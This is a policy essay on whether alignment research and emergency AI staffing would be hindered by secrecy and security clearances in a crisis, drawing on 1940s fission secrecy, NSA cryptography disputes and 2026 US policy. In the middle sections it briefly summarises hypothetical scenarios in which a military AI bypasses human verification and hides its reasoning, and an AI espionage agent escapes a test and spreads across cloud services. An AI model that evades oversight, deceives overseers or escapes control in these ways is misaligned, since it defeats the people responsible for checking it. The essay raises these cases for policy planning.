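That spring, individual scientists held back two crucial results. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later measured this wrongly and gave up on carbon, a mistake that the American result might have corrected. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper that, without his realizing it, described the easiest route to a bomb. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a paper on the first step of that route by two Berkeley physicists, who hadn't seen its connection with fission.

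Around the beginning of June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin became chairman of a small committee at the National Research Council. He wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before publishing them. The committee passed the papers around by mail, released the harmless ones, and planned to send the sensitive ones only to a limited number of scientists. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so their authors would get credit. Within a few weeks, the system covered all American research on fission.

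Government secrecy followed. Aschenbrenner dates the full-scale American bomb effort to December 1941, more than two years after Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter in 1939. *Openness and secrecy* (2012), a history in *Physics Today*, quotes the physicist Gaylord Harnwell's complaint that free research in nuclear physics "ceased abruptly in 1941". According to Inference (2021), the University of California team that discovered plutonium submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war.

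So a field can close within weeks if its members are frightened enough, even if the government takes years to act. The closure also covered basic measurements, such as how many neutrons carbon absorbs. An alignment researcher therefore can't assume her work would stay open just because it is basic science.

But Breit's system didn't require clearances. It worked through scientists who knew each other, so a newcomer might not have known that a withheld paper existed. If AI researchers withheld papers the same way in a crisis, a new recruit could get access to everything on her first day, but only if people in the field knew and trusted her.

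The two situations also differ in ways that make a repeat less likely. Physicists in 1940 were hiding a small number of facts while German troops were overrunning France. AI companies already keep many of their most valuable methods private, so researchers have less left to hide. A company could quickly stop publishing its remaining safety research, but it could still show the work to anyone it chose.

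### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

The NSA tried to restrict academic research on cryptography in peacetime, in the late 1970s, and mostly failed. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles behind modern encryption. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), an internal NSA history records that the agency regarded their technique as classified, even though it accepted that they had worked without classified material.

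In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that publishing cryptography research could break the law on arms exports. Stanford's lawyer thought Martin Hellman and his two students could legally publish their work. He promised that the university would defend Hellman, but warned him that he could still go to jail if convicted. At a symposium that October, Hellman presented the students' papers with both of them beside him on stage. Nobody prosecuted them. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

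The government then tried several other ways to control the research, described by Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, and by Corrigan-Gibbs:

- The Patent Office put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. It threatened him with a fine and two years in prison, but lifted the order within months, after protests.
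- Inman sought a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA's own history describes his bill as "dead on arrival", because both Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls.
- In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds university research, that two proposed projects would harm national security if the researchers published the results. The foundation funded both. It required one of the researchers, Leonard Adleman, to submit potentially classifiable results for review and wait up to 60 days before publishing.

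A study group of nine people, including the NSA's general counsel, proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to journals. Authors could appeal to a five-person committee, and they were free to ignore the result. The group's members neither sought nor received security clearances, and they rejected compulsory review partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found problems in two, which it settled with the authors.

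The process took five years, and the NSA objected to only about 4% of the papers it saw. This is good evidence that classifying academic research is difficult when Congress is unwilling and universities are prepared to resist. It is much weaker evidence about a crisis, because Congress might then take only a week to pass a law that it would ordinarily refuse to consider.

Voluntary review would probably work less well for AI than it did for cryptography. Wallerstein notes that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA understood the subject thoroughly. Alignment research is larger and changes quickly, and no agency understands it that well. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, even the cryptography system broke down after about a decade, as uses for encryption multiplied. Officials who couldn't read every AI paper in an emergency might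 let them all be published, or try something cruder, such as asking every federally funded laboratory to stop publishing.

The review condition on Adleman's grant is the part most likely to return, because agencies pay for much university research and could quickly add a similar clause to new grants. A 60-day wait could last through much of a crisis. It would delay publication, but the researcher might still be able to show her results to colleagues, depending on how the agency wrote the clause.

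Inman's priorities later changed. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decision now, he would ask how quickly the researchers could make encryption available to protect American companies. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) cites an earlier review of scientific secrecy, which similarly concluded that "security through secrecy" policies would chill research and weaken American technology.

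### Signs of greater government control in 2026

Parts of the government already treat advanced AI as decisive for national security. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, warn that AI threatens the assumptions behind current US defenses. They have an institutional interest in that conclusion because they want the nuclear laboratories to take on new work in response. But the War Department's 2027 budget request suggests that senior officials agree. The department requested $58.5 billion for AI and a command-and-control program, including $46 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal" and for deploying frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026).

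The same article reports that Dean Ball, who had just joined OpenAI, warned that testing is moving from civilian bodies to security agencies. The classified NSA benchmark supports his view. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports a similar complaint from Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who said that a developer can decline to hand over its model but can't decline the NSA's label.

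Officials have also controlled who can use some finished models. The administration restored access to Anthropic's blocked models only after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The article also cites a CNBC report that the government must now approve which partners get Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models. A White House official denied this and called participation voluntary. When the administration asked OpenAI to limit a release in June, Sam Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

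The Pentagon has been even more forceful with its own suppliers. During its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the dispute went to federal court. After this, a company that depended on defense contracts would find it hard to refuse a demand for clearances.

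US officials have also reportedly asked to test new models before the UK's AI Security Institute sees them. Testing first wouldn't make anything classified, and the institute could still test the models later. But the arrangement might become a way to keep the institute out if US officials found something alarming and asked the company to delay sharing a model. In *AI 2027*, the British lose access without a secrecy order. OpenBrain has promised to show them its models before deployment, but it counts only external releases as deployment, so they never see the models it keeps for itself.

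None of these measures makes alignment research classified. They give officials influence over who gets a model and when, but the company still decides which researchers can study it on the company's computers.

### Signs that officials prefer voluntary arrangements

Trump has repeatedly chosen weaker controls than his advisers offered him. An earlier draft of the June order would have given the government 90 days with a new model. He rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony and later signed a version with 30 days, saying he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks called the shorter period a game changer for companies.

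Investors would probably resist a takeover. Some told Axios that they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions about access (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). One warned that delays under government control could lower AI companies' value. The leading companies have many wealthy and well-connected backers, and a president who measures success partly by the stock market has reason to listen to them.

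The White House accord of September is voluntary and leaves the checking to the companies and their auditors. Officials on the Super Intelligence Force seem to favor something similar. Scott Kupor, the force's vice chair, suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk. He pointed to existing product liability laws and opposed a broad slowdown. His proposals would leave the companies in charge of their own models.

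The accord and the task force are especially informative because they came after the Hugging Face attack, a smaller version of one of the triggers Aschenbrenner described. The government turned to audits and a task force rather than a takeover. A much worse event, such as an attack that killed people, could still lead to a takeover.

The incoming Democratic majorities in Congress are another obstacle. They would probably be suspicious of a secret project run by the president's appointees. Aschenbrenner expects such a project to cost trillions of dollars, so it would need their votes.

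Officials have largely accepted that advanced AI matters to national security, and they are gaining some control over releases. They have shown much less sign of wanting to run the research. They could still change course quickly, and the president can order agencies to sign classified contracts without announcing it.

### Whether secrecy would cover alignment research

If the government took over a project, some alignment work would become classified almost automatically. A researcher would need a clearance to study the internals of a classified model, even if her question were harmless. Her findings could also reveal how the model was trained, what it could do, or how to remove its safeguards. Officials in a hurry would probably classify everything about the model first and make exceptions later.

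But alignment methods often work on models other than the ones they were tested on. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, for example, developed methods mostly on small public models, and those methods carried over to larger ones. A university group could do that kind of work during a classified project, and the project's staff could then try the best methods on the secret model. The group would be less useful against a failure that appeared only in the most capable model, because it wouldn't know what to look for.

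The government would also have a reason to share what it learned. If a careless foreign project could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, the United States would want that project to use good safety methods. Aschenbrenner himself proposes offering other countries the benefits of AI in exchange for commitments on safety. Those countries would have trouble keeping their commitments if the best safety methods were secret.

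Some safety findings could also help an adversary. A reliable way to make a model obey its owner could help a hostile government build a better weapon, and a description of how a model evades monitoring could help an attacker train another model to do the same. Officials would probably try to release the defensive part of such work, but in many cases the same paper would contain both the defensive and the offensive material.

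Secrecy also creates safety risks. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post from inside OpenAI about the company's Pentagon deal, argues that abuse of AI is harder to detect in classified settings and notes that the public might never have heard about the NSA's overreach without Edward Snowden. Mistakes in alignment work would also be harder to detect in those settings.

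### Partial secrecy

Officials have options between leaving everything open and classifying a whole company. The table lists five possible outcomes, with rough judgments of how likely each is in a crisis.

| Outcome | What someone without a clearance could still study | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Officials classify only intelligence about threats | The model, its logs and all the company's research | Very likely, since they already do this |
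| Officials also classify their own tests of dangerous abilities | The same, without the detailed test results | Very likely for hacking and nuclear weapons |
| Companies and researchers voluntarily stop publishing | Whatever the company or her colleagues choose to show her | Fairly likely |
| Officials classify the most capable model | Older models, competitors' models and general methods | Possible if the government pays for or takes over the model |
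| Officials require clearances for all work at the leading companies | Public models and published research | Unlikely without a war, a major theft or a catastrophe |

The first three outcomes could all happen together without a takeover or any new law. They would make the work slower and more frustrating, but most alignment researchers could keep working.

The fourth is harder to judge because it depends on how far ahead the classified model is. Klare reports that experts expected other companies, including some in China, to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos before long. If the classified model were only three months ahead, outside researchers could soon study something similar and officials would gain little from hiding it, although the crisis could be mostly over by then. If it were two years ahead, roughly how far Aschenbrenner expects openly published models to lag behind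 the best ones, outside researchers might not see the behavior that caused the emergency while it still mattered.

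## How many emergency staff would need clearances

Clearance delays do little harm if only a few emergency posts involve classified information, but a great deal if most of them do. A simple formula illustrates how quickly the harm grows as that share rises. The staffing numbers are invented, so the results are not a forecast.

### A formula for lost work

The formula uses six quantities:

- N is the number of people the emergency needs.
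- s is the share of their posts that require classified information.
- K is the number of suitable people who already hold a clearance.
- t is the number of days a new clearance takes.
- L is the number of days of warning before the crisis starts.
- D is the number of days the crisis lasts.

The number of posts that have to wait for a new clearance is:

U = max(0, sN − K)

The "max" stops the answer from going below zero when there are more cleared people than classified posts. The share of all the emergency labor lost to clearance delays is then:

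(U/N) × min(1, max(0, t − L)/D)

The second part is the fraction of the crisis that passes before the new clearances arrive. It can't be more than 1, even if the clearances arrive after the crisis ends.

Suppose an emergency needs 200 people, 12 suitable people already have clearances, the warning comes 60 days ahead and the crisis lasts 180 days. If a new clearance takes 240 days, one started at the warning would arrive just as the crisis ends. If 10% of the posts require classified information, the 12 cleared people can fill all but eight of those 20 posts, and the emergency staff loses 4% of its labor for the whole crisis. If 60% of the posts require it, 108 stay empty and the loss is 54%.

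With 180 days of warning, the clearances arrive 60 days into the crisis. The losses fall by two-thirds, to about 1.3% and 18%.

The 240 days are close to the current average time for a contractor's Top Secret clearance. The table shows the same calculation with the official contractor averages that ClearanceJobs reported and with the Performance Accountability Council's government-wide figure for High Risk cases.

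| Time to clear a new person | 10% of posts, 60 days' warning | 60% of posts, 60 days' warning | 10% of posts, 180 days' warning | 60% of posts, 180 days' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 days (invented example) | 4% | 54% | 1.3% | 18% |
| 243 days (contractors, Top Secret) | 4% | 54% | 1.4% | 19% |
| 197 days (contractors, Secret) | 3% | 41% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 148 days (whole government, High Risk) | 2% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

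The zeros in the last row are too low because the 148-day average excludes the slowest tenth of cases, and some of the remaining applicants wait much longer than average. For example, if half the applicants took 88 days and half took 208, the average would still be 148, but with 180 days of warning and 60% of posts classified, the surge would lose about 4% of its labor.

Older figures would make the losses look even smaller. GAO found that much of the government's reported data for 2020–2024 understated how long clearances took, because a measurement error affected 95% of completed cases. Agencies say they have since corrected the method.

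Warning of a crisis helps with clearances only if an agency or contractor sponsors researchers in response, because the process doesn't start until then. An agency that sees trouble coming six months ahead but waits four months to submit the paperwork has only 60 days left to get them cleared.

Clearance delays matter little when s, the share of posts that need classified information, is small. With 200 posts and 12 people already cleared, those 12 can fill every post that needs a clearance if s is 6% or less. The surge then loses nothing, even if a new clearance takes three years.

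### Which posts would need classified information

Emergency posts fall roughly into company research, government testing, and intelligence work or support for the officials who have to decide what to do. Two invented staffing plans, each with 200 people, show how s could be low or high.

| Kind of post | Crisis at a company: posts | Of which need a clearance | Crisis on government systems: posts | Of which need a clearance |
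|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company research | 160 | 2 | 50 | 10 |
| Government testing | 30 | 10 | 80 | 50 |
| Intelligence and decision support | 10 | 8 | 70 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 20 (10%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |

The crisis at a company resembles a larger version of the Hugging Face attack. Most staff read transcripts, retrain the AI model or study its internals, and the company owns everything they need. Two staff members hold clearances so they can receive warnings about foreign hackers. A third of the government testers work on classified tests, and the rest do the kind of testing that CAISI has mostly done.

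The crisis on government systems resembles a scenario from LawAI. A classified military AI system watches for strategic threats, and two human analysts are supposed to verify each alert. The system gets around that requirement and starts issuing alerts based on bad data, and when officials question it, it hides its reasoning. Its logs contain a lot of classified information, so nearly everyone who examines the system needs a clearance. If the system was built from a commercial model, the company's researchers can still study that model without clearances.

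Company staff may need clearances too. In another of LawAI's scenarios, a commercial model works out secret facts about spy satellites from public sources, and the Defense Department treats its outputs as classified. The people who search the company's logs for those outputs would then need clearances, at least until somebody had separated the secret passages from the rest. The second plan therefore includes ten company posts that need a clearance.

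The number of government testers who would need clearances depends heavily on which agency does the testing. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that his agency wanted access to all commercial AI models and was in extensive talks with developers. If testing moved from CAISI to the NSA, more testers would probably need clearances even if they asked the same questions, because they would be working in a building that holds other classified information.

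In both plans, decision support has the highest share of staff who would need clearances. An alignment researcher who knows nothing classified might still hear classified information from the next speaker when she briefs the director of national intelligence. She could leave after her briefing, but then she couldn't correct anyone who later drew a mistaken conclusion from her work.

In a crisis that began at a company, the share of emergency staff who would need clearances would probably be closer to 10% than to 60%. But the percentage also depends on whom N includes. LawAI is concerned with experts who go to work for the government. In the company crisis, only 40 of the 200 posts are in government, and 18 of those 40 (45%) need a clearance. So LawAI can be right that clearances are a major barrier to bringing experts into government, even if they barely affect the emergency work as a whole.

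### A few posts that hold up everyone else

The formula treats every post as equally useful, so an empty post counts only as the loss of that post's own work. Some posts matter far more because other people can't continue without their results.

Suppose a classified hacking test takes 240 person-days of work by cleared testers. Twelve testers would finish it in 20 days, but four would need 60. At the company, 150 engineers are waiting for the results to learn which abilities they have to remove from the model. Being eight testers short delays the engineers by 40 days, a loss of 6,000 person-days, or about 17% of the surge's total of 36,000. Under the formula, eight empty posts would be a loss of only 4%.

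That example is pessimistic, because good engineers would find other work for the 40 days, such as running unclassified tests or improving their monitoring. But if the question is whether the company should release the model or keep running it, an extra 150 engineers can't answer it in the testers' place.

A classified test result does not legally block a release, though few companies would want to release a model in an emergency while the NSA was still testing it. However, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing an undisclosed national security concern, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office. A company's engineers can't fix a problem that officials won't describe to them, so one engineer cleared to hear the explanation may help more than fifty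 without clearances.

An agency with 12 cleared experts would usually do better to staff the test that decides the release first, and accept unfilled positions in work that nobody is waiting for. Spreading the experts evenly across teams might leave that test short of people.

### Working around a missing clearance

#### Cleared intermediaries

If only a small part of each job is secret, one cleared person can handle that part for a whole team. If each cleared person served a team of five, only 24 of the 120 classified posts in the high case would need a clearance. Twelve of those 24 can already be filled, so the loss would fall from 54% to 6%.

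AI specialists with security clearances may already be working inside the NSA. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes them helping the agency evaluate and strengthen commercial models, and connects the arrangement with an Anthropic engineering partnership. People who know both the company's model and the agency's concerns would be ideal intermediaries.

The intermediary has to know what to ask for and what she may repeat. If an agency must approve each message, a team of five could spend much of its time waiting for her. Relying on an intermediary also works badly when the team needs to study the secret material itself, because nobody can summarize a million words of classified transcripts well enough for a colleague to find a pattern that the intermediary missed.

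#### Unclassified summaries

A written summary can reach far more people than an intermediary. In one of LawAI's scenarios, an AI espionage agent escapes from an intelligence agency's test and spreads through commercial cloud services in several countries. The experts write descriptions of its behavior so that cloud providers can find copies of it. Most of the providers' staff would have no American clearance, so the descriptions would have to be unclassified to be useful.

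Summaries are best for instructions, such as which network traffic to block or which part of a model to retrain. They are worse for explaining the reasons, which usually depend on details that officials want to protect. An agency could write and approve templates before a crisis, leaving only a few facts to fill in.

Getting officials to share summaries is a bigger problem than writing them. Officials who stopped CAISI from publishing even unclassified assessments may be slow to release summaries of classified ones in a crisis. But sharing a summary privately with 50 engineers is a much smaller step than publishing it.

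#### Substitute test questions

Testers without clearances can write unclassified questions that resemble classified ones, as OpenAI did for nuclear weapons. To test these substitutes, a cleared team could give both sets to ten older models and compare the scores. If both sets ranked the models in nearly the same order, a company could use the substitute set for daily work and the classified set for occasional checks.

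This would make retraining much faster, because engineers could test each new version themselves. But testing ten older models can't establish whether the two sets would still agree for a model far more capable than any of them, which is the kind most likely to cause an emergency. Training against the substitute questions could also teach the model to pass them without removing the dangerous ability. Engineers could therefore use the substitute to learn that a model needs more work, but a passing result would be poor evidence for officials that it is safe.

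#### National laboratories and research centers

The quickest way to fill a classified post is to choose someone who already has a clearance. The national laboratories and federally funded research centers such as MITRE and RAND employ many such people. LawAI counts the laboratories among the government's main sources of AI expertise, but says the government's AI teams are typically small and overextended.

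It is unclear how many people have both a clearance and the right AI skills. LawAI's first recommendation is for agencies to list their AI experts and their clearances, which suggests that officials don't know. *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites reports that the War Department can't reliably identify which of its people are capable in AI. The real number, K, could be 12 or 300, and at 120 the high case would lose nothing.

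Agencies can bring in outside organizations quickly if the right contract already exists. In an indefinite delivery contract, an agency agrees on general terms with one or more suppliers and orders specific work later. Experts told LawAI that such an order takes a few weeks, or at most one to two months. Without an existing contract, choosing a supplier sometimes takes up to two years.

Contractors may test a model and advise officials, but only a government employee can make a decision that requires discretion on the government's behalf. An agency must have enough expertise of its own to judge contractors' advice. If it has none, its officials will be approving conclusions they can't check, however many cleared contractors it hires.

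#### Interim access

Interim access would help more than any of these if agencies granted it freely. If staff could read classified material after the preliminary determination, which takes 24 days on average in High Risk cases, a surge with 60 days of warning would lose nothing even in the high case. With no warning, it would lose about 7%.

Those numbers are a best case. The Performance Accountability Council's target for the end of fiscal year 2028 is 45 days for most High Risk cases, longer than the average it reports now. With a 45-day wait and no warning, the high case would lose 13.5%.

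LawAI heard that agencies differ in what they let people with interim clearances see, and that some restrict access so much that the clearance is hardly useful. Agencies could agree in advance on what an interim clearance lets an AI expert see, which would probably save more time than hiring extra investigators.

### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), Trump ordered a more direct solution. He gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Its members would be AI experts from outside government who help with national security problems "as needed". OPM had to work with the Homeland Security secretary and consult the intelligence agencies, the War and Energy departments and several White House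 officials.

The deadline was October 3, 2026. It is unclear whether OPM met it, though a first planning meeting might have been enough to meet it. Neither the government nor the companies seem to have announced members, a budget or a target size. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* adds only that the members will be "top" experts.

The memorandum's public text doesn't require members of the reserve to hold clearances, and it doesn't tell agencies to sponsor them in advance. The classified annex may contain such rules. The public text defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again, so some of the emergency planning may be in the annex.

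The missing rule would greatly affect the loss. If the reserve recruited 100 people and cleared them before the crisis, K would rise from 12 to 112, and the loss in the high case would fall from 54% to 4%. If it recruited them without clearing them, they would wait as long as anyone else to start classified work, and the loss would stay at 54%. The government would still have their names and a contract ready.

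Small Wars Journal calls the reserve novel and untested, and lists clearance timelines among its practical problems. The idea dates back to at least 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) proposed a civilian digital reserve modeled on the military one, whose members would work for the government at least 38 days a year. This regular work would help with clearances by giving agencies a reason to sponsor people before an emergency.

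LawAI suggests something similar with its "zero-hour" arrangements. An agency hires or contracts experts, puts them through the clearance process, and then lets them return to their usual jobs until it needs them. A contractor's employee keeps a clearance only while her employer can reasonably expect her to need classified information, and she needs a new one after more than 24 months without access. An agency would therefore have to give these experts some classified work, perhaps an annual exercise, to keep their clearances active.

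Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the reserve has no dedicated funding and no basis in statute, so a later president could drop it. The group wants Congress to use the annual defense bill to create a reserve of experts who already have clearances. That reserve would be harder to drop, but it would take longer to create, and a crisis could come first.

Reservists from AI companies might also be unavailable when the government called them. If a company's model caused the emergency, the company would want to keep its best safety researchers. If half of the 100 cleared reservists stayed with their employers, the high case would lose 29% instead of 4%. But some of those who stayed would be doing the most useful work available, and their clearances would let them act as intermediaries.

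### Hiring, pay and secure workspace

Slow hiring can reduce a surge's labor more than slow clearances can. If all 200 people join federal agencies, hiring takes 120 days, and hiring and vetting both begin 60 days before the crisis, everyone arrives 60 days late. The surge then loses a third of its labor even without clearance delays. Clearances add less than 3 percentage points to that loss if 10% of posts are classified, but 36 points if 60% are, for a total loss of about 69%.

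The legal routes for bringing outside experts into government all have limits. According to LawAI, one program lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits but excludes for-profit companies, where many of the best safety researchers work. Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from companies, but not to do work that regular employees already do. New staff then need laptops, accounts and building passes, which normally take a few weeks.

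The US Tech Force, which brings engineers into government for one or two years, had reportedly onboarded only 10 people by June 2026. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had promised "a thousand great engineers", according to Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*. By comparison, the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

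A government that needed months to bring in the Tech Force's first ten engineers would probably struggle to place 200 specialists in a few weeks, even if none of them needed a clearance. The Tech Force is a weak guide to an emergency, though, because it had only just started and recruits mainly early-career people to modernize government software.

Pay may be less of an obstacle than it was. A rule that OPM completed in August 2026 allows salaries of $400,000 for up to 400 national security positions (Sandiford, 2026, *400 federal positions will now earn salaries of $400,000*). That would cover the whole hypothetical surge, if other programs haven't filled the positions first. Leading researchers can earn much more at AI companies, but many would accept a pay cut for six months of urgent work. They would find it harder to give up their shares. LawAI expects conflict-of-interest rules to deter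 people who hold stock in AI companies, although contractors' employees are generally exempt from the rules that apply to federal staff.

People with clearances also need secure places to work. NSPM-11 called for a plan for high-security AI computing facilities and a test range, but made building the test range depend on Congress funding it. In the high case, which has 120 classified posts, secure facilities with room for 40 extra people would leave 80 posts empty, even if everyone held a clearance on the first day.

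### Citizenship

It is unclear what share of AI researchers in the United States are non-citizens. LawAI gives no figure, and estimates of the immigrant share include many people who have become citizens. The share of non-citizens matters because most of them would be ineligible for clearances even with more warning or faster processing.

Suppose 80 of the 200 people are non-citizens. If 10% of posts are classified, the 120 citizens can easily fill those 20, and the non-citizens can do company research. If 60% are classified, all 120 citizens would have to take classified posts whatever their skills, and non-citizens would fill all the unclassified ones. Any classified posts beyond those 120 would stay empty for the whole crisis.

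Some government programs exclude non-citizens before clearances come up. War Force, the defense branch of the Tech Force, set out in July 2026 to fill hundreds of engineering posts and accepted only US citizens, according to *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (Jamison, 2026).

The Commerce Department's June 12 order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States, according to the Office of Senator Schiff. It is unclear whether the order exempted permanent residents, as export rules usually do.

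A similar order in a crisis could bar non-citizens even from company research that is otherwise open to them. If it kept those 80 people away from the model for three weeks of a 180-day crisis, the surge would lose nearly 5% of its labor, slightly more than it would lose to clearance delays in the low case. If the order lasted the whole crisis, the surge would lose 40%. An official who wanted to restrict foreign users could avoid most of that loss by exempting the people trying to fix the model.
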